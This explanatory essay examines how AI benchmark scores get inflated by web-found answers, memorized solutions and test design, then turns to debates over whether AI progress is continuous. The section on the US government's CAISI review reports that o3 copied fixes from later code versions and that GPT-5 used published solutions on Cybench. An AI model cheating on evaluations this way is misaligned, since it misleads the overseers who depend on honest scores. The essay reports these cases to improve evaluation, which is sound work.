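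- In metadata leakage, the search results include an address that names the test or belongs to a site that commonly hosts exam questions. The agent may never open the page.
- In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and its answer.

The researchers tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions, including 149 from Humanity's Last Exam. Medical exam questions are especially likely to turn up in a web search because revision websites, question banks and forums reproduce them. Software compared each page's text with the question, and another language model judged whether the page gave away the answer. People checked this model's judgments on one of the sets and found that it caught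 83 percent of the real cases, with no false alarms.

The last two columns below give the agent's overall score. The two before them combine the questions with an explicit answer leak, which the paper divides into separate groups.

| Test | Questions | Answer found | Correct when found | Score without web | Score with web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 97% | 89% | 91% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 98% | 92% | 95% |
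| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 95% | 72% | 87% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 74% | 28% | 41% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 3 | 100% | 15% | 25% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 89% | 73% | 76% |

Wang and colleagues write that the agent was over 95 percent accurate once it had found an answer, however hard the test was. Their figures support this on most of the tests but not on MedXpertQA or Medbullets. An agent can find an answer and still fail to use it. For example, some websites list the options in a different order, which misled the agent until it had reasoned for another turn or two.

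The paper also tracked the agent's provisional answers from turn to turn. On MedMCQA, 19 percent were right just before the agent found the answer and 79 percent were right just after. Both figures come from the same questions, so the jump is good evidence that the agent used what it found. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers counted a turn without a provisional answer as wrong.

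### The estimate of 4 percent

Wang and colleagues' main result is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percent. The figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8 percent on all 149 questions and 20.8 percent on the 77 with no leakage of any grade. The difference measures inflation only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, which the researchers assume.

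The counts make that assumption doubtful. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which added at most about two percentage points to its score. Most of the difference comes from 66 questions where a suspicious address appeared in the search results but the agent saw neither the question nor the answer on a page. It got 27 percent of these right, perhaps because they were easier or because the detector missed some leaks.

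On MedQA and MedMCQA, by contrast, the agent did better on the questions with no leakage. This is probably because an agent searches longer when a question is hard for it and so has more chances to come across a copy of the test.

Contamination may have raised the score most on MedMCQA, because the agent found answers to almost a quarter of the questions. The size of the effect depends on how well the agent would have done on those questions without the leak. If it would have matched its 84 percent accuracy on questions with only metadata leakage, the leaked answers added about 2.5 points to the total score. If it would have matched its 72 percent accuracy without the web, they added about 5.4 points. Web access raised the score by almost 15 points overall, so leaked answers explain less than half of the gain under either assumption.

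Frequent leakage may inflate a score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99 percent with the web and 97 percent without it, so it could have answered nearly all of those questions anyway.

Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, probably because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Valyu's leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in that database. Han and colleagues' definition would not count these source articles as contamination, because they predate the test and were not derived from it. Finding the relevant article is also what a doctor would want a research assistant to do. It is a problem only if the test is meant to show whether the agent could have reached the conclusion without the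 article.

### The US government's review of coding and security tests

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published around the start of December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use the term "solution contamination" for cases in which a model gets information that improperly reveals a task's solution. Under the definition in CAISI's fuller write-up, the information must go beyond what the tester intended and what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates.

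SWE-bench Verified gives an AI agent a real bug report from an open-source software project, along with the code from before the fix. An agent that takes the test years later with internet access can download a newer version of the program and copy the fix. Programmers often look things up, but they can't do this when fixing a new bug because the fixed version doesn't exist yet. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed.

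CAISI used a language model to search its old test records, and people checked the cases of successful cheating the model flagged. OpenAI's o3 had read a later version of the code and used it to solve 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The reviewers found no such case among the other models they checked. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from past competitions, they found that GPT-5 had used a published solution three times and o3 once. These cases made up 0.1 percent of the SWE-bench Verified records and 0.3 percent of the Cybench ones.

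Hamin and Edelman present the percentages as lower bounds because their search could have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common. The two models found using published solutions on Cybench were among the more recent and capable ones, and GPT-5 succeeded more often than o3, so rates from 2025 may not predict the rates for later models well.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

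Web access turned out to be a minor problem for SWE-bench Verified compared with what models had learned in training. OpenAI released the test's 500 tasks in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision.

Some of the tests that check bug fixes reject correct ones. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In one task, the tests require a function name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

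The models' training data also included some of the official fixes. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with hints about particular tasks, each could reproduce details of the official fix, sometimes word for word. Blocking internet access doesn't prevent this, because the answer is already in the model's weights. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required and correctly identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

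A model can score higher by remembering repairs, even though flawed tests lower scores. OpenAI's percentages imply about 82 flawed tasks, which it described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A programmer who solved all the other tasks would score about 84 percent. The best score was below that, at 80.9 percent, when OpenAI published its analysis, but R&D World's table from June lists 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

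If OpenAI's count is right, Mythos 5 must have passed around 60 of the flawed tasks. Some of those passes may be good guesses, since an experienced programmer can sometimes predict what a project would call a new function. Others probably came from memory. A rise from 81 to 95 percent is therefore weak evidence that the models improved at programming, although they may well have.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks reject correct repairs, while others accept incomplete ones, so correcting them could raise or lower a model's score.

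## A web-search test answered from memory

Blocking the web doesn't stop a model from reciting a bug fix it memorized in training. Memory can also raise scores on a test of web searching, where it replaces the ability the test is meant to measure. The clearest case is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025 to measure how persistently and inventively an AI agent searches for hard-to-find facts. Han and colleagues had recommended it as a better test of search agents than closed-book exams.

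### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and the people who wrote them started from the answers. *LakeQA* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The writer picks a fact and adds clues until it is the only one that fits them all.
2. The writer checks that up to five simple searches don't reveal the answer and that leading models of the time can't find it.
3. If another person finds the answer within ten minutes, the writer makes the question harder.

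Chen, Ma and colleagues give an example question in *BrowseComp-Plus*. It asks for a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who has a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Three web pages are enough to confirm the answer, but no single clue narrows the search much, so finding the title can take hours.

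This makes answers easy to grade, but it also helps a model that can guess them. A model that can recall the bread publication can search for its title, confirm the clues and finish in a few steps. It gets the same credit as a model that had to find the publication by reading dozens of pages.

### Answers without any tools

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) describes three experiments on how much models rely on such guesses. In the first, the researchers removed all tools and gave each model four tries per question, counting a question as solved if any try was right. MiniMax M2.5, an openly available Chinese model, solved 44.5 percent of the questions on BrowseComp. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, solved 62 percent on *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese test whose writers also worked backwards from the answers.

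Four tries are generous, because a user wouldn't know which answer was right. MiniMax's single-try average could be as low as 11 percent, if it got each solved question right only once. But the extra tries can't account for the whole score. When Chen and colleagues asked older models BrowseComp questions without tools, Claude Opus 4 got 2.4 percent right in one try, and four tries at that rate could yield at most 9.7 percent.

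The scores may be higher because newer and larger models know more. GPT-5 scored 26.2 percent without tools in the same experiment, while *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) reports that the smaller GPT-5 mini scored only 2 percent on a sample of the questions. Models may also have seen the test. Chen and colleagues suspected this of GPT-5 and o3, the only models they tried that scored well from memory, and *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that BrowseComp answers have leaked online.

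Closed-book scores alone can't show whether a model saw leaked answers or guessed from broad knowledge, and the two problems need different fixes. New questions about equally old facts would remove the benefit of leaked answers, but a model with broad knowledge might still guess many of the new answers.

### Similar totals from different abilities

The researchers also recorded how many points each model gained when it got its tools back. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the second model below, is also Chinese and openly available.

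| BrowseComp, best of four tries | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without tools | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| Gain from tools | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
| Solved with tools | 73.0% | 69.8% |

The totals are only 3.2 points apart, but tools account for 71 percent of DeepSeek's total and 39 percent of MiniMax's. Someone who needs an agent to find facts that no model has memorized would probably do better with DeepSeek, even though MiniMax has the higher total.

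The subtraction gives only a rough split. MiniMax could probably have found some of the answers it remembered by searching, but the subtraction counts them all as memory. A fairer comparison uses only the questions each model missed without tools. With tools, MiniMax gained 28.5 of the 55.5 points it had missed, or 51 percent, and DeepSeek gained 49.4 of 79.6, or 62 percent. This reduces DeepSeek's lead in searching from 21 points to 11.

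Even this calculation assumes that searching never makes a model miss a question it could have answered from memory. If MiniMax lost 5 points that way, it must have gained 33.5 points from questions it couldn't answer without searching. The questions each model couldn't answer from memory may also differ in difficulty.

The researchers also switched off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning in the run without tools, but left MiniMax's settings alone. With reasoning, DeepSeek might have worked out more answers from what it knew, so its 20.4 percent score may be too low and its measured gain from tools too high.

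### Searching after the evidence is gone

For the second experiment, the researchers needed to control what a search could find, which is impossible on the live web. They used BrowseComp-Plus, in which Chen and colleagues paired 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Chen and colleagues built the collection by giving o3 the answers and having it look for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages and marking the ones that contained the answer. The rest of the collection is pages that came up in related searches but don't help answer the questions.

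The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers deleted every supporting page from the search index and let the models search what was left. On average, the models solved 6.2 percent of the questions in four tries, compared with 26.1 percent when they had no search tool. MiniMax fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent and Kimi K2.6 from 25.5 to 2.3. The researchers concluded that agents mostly use search to confirm answers they already have, and that this process breaks down when they find no confirmation. They call this "intrinsic knowledge dependence".

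Differences in the prompts might explain why the models did worse with search than with no tool, which a weak search tool can't explain by itself. The closed-book prompt told a model to "make your best educated guess" if it was unsure. The search prompt given to most models told them to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that remembered an answer but found no support for it may have followed this instruction and withheld the answer, which the scoring counts as an error.

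Search agents often decline to answer. Rousseau and colleagues gave twelve of them only irrelevant documents for BrowseComp-Plus questions. The agents answered 0.4 percent correctly and 30 percent incorrectly. They said they didn't know in 32 percent of cases, used up their searches in 21 percent, and never gave a properly marked answer in the rest. These were mostly small models that knew almost none of the answers to begin with, so the experiment can't show how often an agent discards a correct answer.

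Misleading documents are another possible cause. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. The model DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4 percent of them correctly from memory, but only 11.0 percent when the researchers put Google results in its prompt. The bad results alone about halved its score, since R1 wasn't running its own searches to confirm a guess. Many of the documents left in the BrowseComp-Plus index look relevant too.

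It is also odd to treat this result as a sign of dependence on memory. A model that relied on its memory above all would have kept its remembered answers and scored about 26 percent. These models mostly gave those answers up, as a careful researcher might after finding no support for them. The experiment is good evidence that a failed search can override correct knowledge, but it shows little about how models search when the evidence is available. Repeating it with the instruction to guess, and counting refusals separately from wrong answers, would help settle the question.

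### Where the search queries come from

In the third experiment, the researchers studied ordinary searches on BrowseComp-Plus, with the supporting pages in place. They traced whether each query's key information had first appeared in a retrieved page or in the model's own reasoning. In every model they examined, more than half of the queries used key information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning, and the share passed 60 percent later in the search.

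That would be expected if models guess an answer and then check it. But the count also includes sensible ideas about where to look. Someone working on the bread question might search for food-technology institutes in West Bengal before any page had mentioned one. That query would count as the searcher's own idea even if they had no answer in mind.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, offer some evidence against the simplest version of the memory explanation, that agents answer straight from memory. They compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. On the same question, an agent that retrieved the pages containing the answer was usually right, while one that missed them almost never was. Agents answering straight from memory would often have been right without those pages.

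A model can still guess the answer and then search to check it, and if the guess is right, it will retrieve the right page too. To distinguish this from finding the answer by searching, a tester needs questions whose answers no model could have guessed.

### Questions about the last 90 days

The paper's test, LiveBrowseComp, has 335 questions of this kind. The researchers collected recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They kept obscure ones, such as films with few ratings and no box-office income, because models can learn about famous events within days through updates. One question leads to an eight-minute film from March 2026, made partly by a company named after a budgeting method from the 1970s.

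Every question depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Checkers looked for older pages with the same facts and rejected the question if they found any. Three other people then tried to answer each remaining question with web search, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

A separate group of people tried questions from both tests and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the LiveBrowseComp ones, so the new questions were about as hard for people as the old ones.

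Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent on LiveBrowseComp. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The paper reports a typical fall of 25 to 40 points, although the falls in its table range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6. On BrowseComp, agents finished a cluster of questions after only a few steps. This cluster largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp, which is good evidence that agents had been checking remembered answers on some BrowseComp questions.

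Memory may not explain the whole fall. If it did, the models that could answer the most questions from memory should have fallen furthest. The table below covers the six models in the blocked-evidence experiment. The closed-book column counts the best of four tries, and the two search columns give the average of four.

| Model | Closed-book | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Fall in points |
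|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

The paper gives DeepSeek's closed-book score as 22.5 percent in one place and 20.4 in another. MiniMax answered about twice as many questions correctly from memory as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less. Kimi K2.5 answered the fewest from memory, and its score fell almost as much as MiniMax's. Closed-book scores may miss part of what memory contributes, since a model that can't answer from memory may still use it to choose which institutes or people to look up. Asking about obscure recent events removes that help too.

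The search tool may account for some of the fall. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.9 percent with keyword search and 70.1 percent with a tool that searched the same documents by meaning. That 14-point difference is half the average fall. On LiveBrowseComp, all the models used one commercial search service, whose index may cover obscure new pages poorly. The human results rule out this explanation only if people's search engines had the same gaps.

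The comparison between MiniMax and DeepSeek best supports the researchers' view. They were one point apart on BrowseComp, but DeepSeek led by about ten points on LiveBrowseComp, where memory was almost no help. This result is consistent with the earlier split into memory and search.

The change in rankings was smaller than the paper suggests. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order, was 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. The same three models lead both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, and much of the change in order came from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without it, the scores in the paper's table give a correlation of about 0.92.

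Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between searching and remembering on EvoBrowseComp, which they built from facts that appeared in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2 percent with tools and 9.0 percent without them.

Such questions soon need replacing. A model trained in late 2026 may have read about the events behind both tests, so its closed-book score could start to rise again. Wang and colleagues have AI agents write their questions so that they can replace old ones cheaply. LiveBrowseComp is much more expensive to renew because it depends on paid writers and several rounds of human checking.

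## Do these results count as continuous progress?

Models answered from memory on BrowseComp, which was designed to measure searching, and searched for answers on SimpleQA, which was designed to measure memory. The table lists both cases with the other six.

| Test | Earlier method | New method | Does the score still reflect the target ability? | Did the gain carry over to fresh tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
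| TPC-D, speed on unexpected database queries | Computing each answer when asked | Storing totals while loading the data | No | Only for queries that the vendor had prepared for |
| WikiText-103, text prediction | Predicting from fixed weights | Looking up similar text, or training on the test text | Partly | Yes, though much of the gain came from copied text |
| AIME, contest mathematics | Reasoning and calculating unaided | Running Python | Partly, since code can replace insight | Yes, if the model has Python |
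| Mathematical Olympiad | Searching for machine-checked proofs | Writing proofs in English | Yes | Yes, the problems are new every year |
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles | Combining hand-written operations | Writing thousands of programs, or reasoning at length | Disputed | Mostly on hidden puzzles, much less on ARC-AGI-3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | Relying on written notes | Keeping private reasoning between moves | Yes | Yes, on hidden games |
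| SimpleQA, factual recall | Remembering | Searching the web | No | Probably, since leaked copies explained little of the gain |
| BrowseComp, web search | Searching | Remembering an answer and checking it | Partly | No, scores fell by 14 to 36 points on recent events |

The last two columns often differ. For example, web search would raise scores on new SimpleQA questions about as much as on the old ones, but the scores still wouldn't measure recall.

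BrowseComp differs from the rest because nobody added a tool or relaxed a rule. A tester can fix the conditions without fixing the mechanism.

A score can also be valid or meaningless whether it jumps within a month or rises slowly over years.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied old technologies to see how often progress comes in jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with a metric, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. The researchers collect past records, work out the average yearly progress up to the last one, and calculate

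jump in years = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose the last record was 600 units, progress had been 2 units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 200/2 = 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with logarithms of the values.

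Subtracting the elapsed time means that a century's worth of progress after a century of stagnation doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. It found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these counts as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The two AI trends were the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates in an image-recognition contest. Neither contained a jump equal to ten or more years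 of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, a neural network, won the image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning.

Whether these results count as continuous progress depends heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years' worth of progress in the speed of sending a short message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

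### Which systems belong to the trend

Calculating a jump requires choosing which earlier systems make up the trend and which curve to fit to them. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used the largest warships of Britain's Royal Navy as a stand-in. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to those warships. But the warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a curve that allows for this reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

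A metric's rule about what qualifies can create a jump on its own. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight, at 106 knots. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress in delivering a military payload. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had the range to cross the ocean, so the record reflected 16 years of improvement in their speed all at once. Scores on a benchmark can jump in the same way if it bans tools for years and then allows them.

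In a recent example, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 percent in March 2026 and 7.8 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and up to 99.9 percent with its own memory features. The table applies AI Impacts' formula to each score, treating the dates as whole months.

| Earlier trend | Jump with 62.7% | Jump with 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, about 1.8 points a month | 28 months | 48 months |
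| Exponential, doubling every month | 1.0 months | 1.7 months |

If the earlier trend is linear, including the adapter score adds 20 months to the jump. If it is exponential, there is hardly any jump, whichever score is used. AI Impacts leans toward exponential curves when the shape is unclear, but this one would have passed 100 percent by November, so it couldn't have lasted. Both trends also rest on only two earlier points, the minimum needed to fit one, so neither answer is very reliable.

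The percentage scale also made it impossible for any ARC-AGI-3 result in September to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At the straight-line rate of 22 points a year, even a perfect score would have been only four years early. Many AI benchmarks are young and their scores rise quickly, so a search for ten-year jumps will find few in AI, even if new methods regularly cause abrupt changes.

### Christiano's case for smooth progress

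Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about continuity in 2021, before their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that people care about and invest in, because when many teams compete to build something valuable, one of them will usually have built a slightly worse version first. He expects big jumps mainly where few people have tried. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his best-known forecast, that world economic output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

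AI Impacts' data offer some support. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they reflected the purpose of the work. Sixteen measured product features, such as a ship's size, and averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each. Six measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and averaged 0.3 each. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the sizes of Royal Navy warships account for 17 of the 73 jumps in the first group, and the second group has only six metrics.

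TPC-D shows the same pattern within one test. Vendors had invested heavily in database speed, yet Oracle's Power score improved far more than its total run time, which is closer to how long a customer waits. This fits Christiano's view if he can choose total run time as the measure, but Yudkowsky objects to choosing the measure after the result is known.

### Yudkowsky's objection and his alternative

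Yudkowsky accepts that people can nearly always find a smooth curve in hindsight, but he doubts that it would have told them anything useful beforehand. He compares the gradualists' argument to a "shell game", in which they point to a smooth trend in one quantity and then expect smoothness in another. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, it earns a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Anyone who later finds the right scale will see the same steady growth in both years.

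Christiano answered that he was willing to predict gradual change in revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky wanted to name. Yudkowsky was reluctant to name one because he thinks the changes that matter are hard to specify in advance, which makes his position difficult to test. Christiano's is easier to test, but he can still attribute a jump to a lack of earlier investment. He does at least say that a jump should count more against him the more people had already worked on the problem.

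Yudkowsky would compare two methods by asking how much more data or computing the old one would have needed to match the new one. In 2021, a system called EfficientZero learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. Its average score was 2.7 times that of the best earlier system given the same amount of play. Yudkowsky thought the ratio of scores was meaningless and wanted to know how many frames the older method would have needed to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed about four times as many.

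Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. But he guessed that the previous two years had brought a fourfold and then a twofold improvement, so another fourfold one didn't surprise him much. He added that few people had been working on the problem.

This unit suits several of the cases above. In Khandelwal and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, lookup helped more than a 30-fold increase in training text. Greenblatt estimated that letting GPT-4o correct its failures on ARC-AGI-1 reduced the number of programs he needed by about 92 percent.

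The unit isn't useful when the old method can never match the new one. For example, a closed-book model can't recall the name of a film made after its training ended, however much computing it has.

### Gwern on GPT-3

Matthew Barnett plotted the best Penn Treebank perplexity by year and judged that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend. He called this a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one.

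Gwern replied that perplexity had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. The curve did not indicate that a model would be a toy at one level of perplexity and useful at a slightly lower one. GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted this from the curve. He also thought it was important that the trend had continued at all, because many researchers had expected improvement to stop as models grew.

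Barnett found it suspicious that people could measure the smooth quantity but found the jumpy one hard to define. He cited a study of a Google chatbot in which people's ratings of its replies for sense and specificity rose almost in a straight line as its perplexity fell.

Gwern is right that people couldn't tell from the curve what GPT-3 would be able to do. But an ability can grow gradually without anyone predicting it, so failed predictions don't prove that the abilities arrived suddenly. Perplexity can also overstate progress. RETRO's score on WikiText-103 depended a good deal on copied text, so a forecaster who trusted it would have inferred an enormous advance in language modelling.

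### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, is a good test case because the metric is hard to dispute. Earlier programs judged a position largely by playing out many random games from it. AlphaGo added neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. Programs earn their ratings by winning games, which is the ability the ratings are meant to measure, so the new method couldn't raise the rating without improving that ability. The only remaining question is whether the improvement was continuous.

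Forecasters on Metaculus were somewhat surprised. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI would beat a top player in 2016 was around 30 percent until January, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion. The estimate then jumped to 90 percent. Just before the match with Lee, forecasters gave AlphaGo a 64 percent chance of winning. These odds are weak evidence about the trend, since DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough when the first question opened, and the jump to 90 percent followed an announcement.

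Christiano tried to measure the jump, and his figures give three different answers. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is a unit of handicap between players of different strength. He also used Elo ratings, which rise as a player beats stronger opponents, and estimated that programs had previously gained about 200 points a year.

| Comparison | Improvement | Years of progress at the old rate | Years that passed | Jump |
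|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, compared with the programs of 2012 | 4 to 5 stones | 4 to 5 | 4 | 0 to 1 years |
| DeepMind's 2017 successor, compared with AlphaGo | 8 stones | 8 | 2 | 6 years |
| The 2017 successor, compared with the programs of 2012 | 3,200 Elo points | 16 | 5 | 11 years |

AlphaGo's success, though widely seen as a surprise, was on trend by the measure in the first row of the table, while the last row puts the same line of work 11 years ahead of trend, enough to pass AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump. Christiano thought that at least two of those years came from using more powerful hardware during play, and that the ratings exaggerated the strongest programs' lead because they were based on games among DeepMind's own systems. His overall guess was about ten years.

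Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones because he suspected that someone had searched for a unit that would make AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so the unit wasn't chosen to fit the result. But people still made other choices afterwards, including which version of the program to count and how to convert stones into Elo points.

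Christiano attributes the jump to a large laboratory taking up computer Go, which had until then been a field of individual programmers. He expects fewer such surprises in areas that already attract billions of dollars. Gwern concludes instead that the trend continued only because someone invented a new method, since the older search method had stalled well below the level of the champions.

### Giving old systems the new method

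When a new model and a new tool arrive together, a tester can separate their effects by scoring both the old and new models with and without the tool.

On a hypothetical test, the old model scores 20 alone and 45 with the tool, while the new model scores 30 alone and 70 with it. A chart that compares the old model alone with the new model and its tool shows a gain of 50 points. If the tester switches models first, the new model adds 10 points (20 to 30) and the tool adds 40. If the tester adds the tool first, the tool adds 25 points (20 to 45) and the new model adds the other 25.

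The two answers differ by 15 points because the new model uses the tool better than the old one did. Those 15 points require both the new model and the tool, so no calculation can show which is responsible for them. Averaging the two orders would give the model 17.5 points, but that is only a convention. A buyer who will have the tool either way should look at the rise from 45 to 70. Someone who wants to know what the model can do unaided should look at the rise from 20 to 30.

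The next table adds two real cases from earlier sections. In the perplexity row, lower scores are better.

| Case | Old model alone | Old model with method | New model alone | New model with method | New model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | 20 | 45 | 30 | 70 | 10 or 25 of 50 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, o3 and GPT-5.5, with tools | 21 | 24.9 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 20.4 or 27.3 of 31.2 points |
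| WikiText-2 perplexity, plain and stronger LSTM, with dynamic evaluation | 103.4 | 59.8 | 66.1 | 44.3 | 37.3 or 15.5 of 59.1 points |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the model accounts for at least about two-thirds of the gain in either order, so the conclusion that OpenAI's models improved doesn't depend on the order chosen. The tools may also have changed between 2025 and 2026. On WikiText-2, the better network accounts for 63 percent or 26 percent of the gain, depending on the order. The perplexity scale exaggerates this spread. Measured in loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the network's share is between 35 and 53 percent.

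We can use the same reasoning to roughly split the 91-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Sol scored 7.8 percent without memory features, and Astra scored 98.6 percent with them at maximum reasoning effort. If memory features would have raised Sol's score on the hidden games to no more than the 38.3 percent it reached on the public ones, the new model accounts for at least 55 of the 91 points, whether we count the change of model or the addition of memory features first.

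*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compares older and newer models after giving them the same practice. Developers increasingly train models for the kinds of questions found on popular benchmarks, for example by using other multiple-choice exams. This breaks no rule and involves no leaked questions, but newer models tend to have had more of it. On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing. After the researchers trained every model on the same practice material, this advantage largely disappeared, and abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models appeared more gradually.

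This is good evidence that preparation explained much of the apparent progress at a given level of computing. The best models may still have been improving, because developers were also using far more computing. Practice also changes what the test measures. The score then partly reflects how well a model learns from practice, which matters less to someone who will use the model as released.

An equalizing test isn't always possible. Companies retire old models, and an old model may never have learned to call a tool or read a long history. The method may also be part of the model, in which case a tester can't separate the two.

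### Did reasoning models break the trend?

Reasoning models such as o3 raise this last problem, because they learned in training to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch AI tracks progress across many tests with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four scores per model from a set of more than three dozen benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

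A formula from Epoch's related mathematics index shows how models that took different tests can share one scale. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. If it is one unit above and *a* is 1, its chance is 73 percent. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers.

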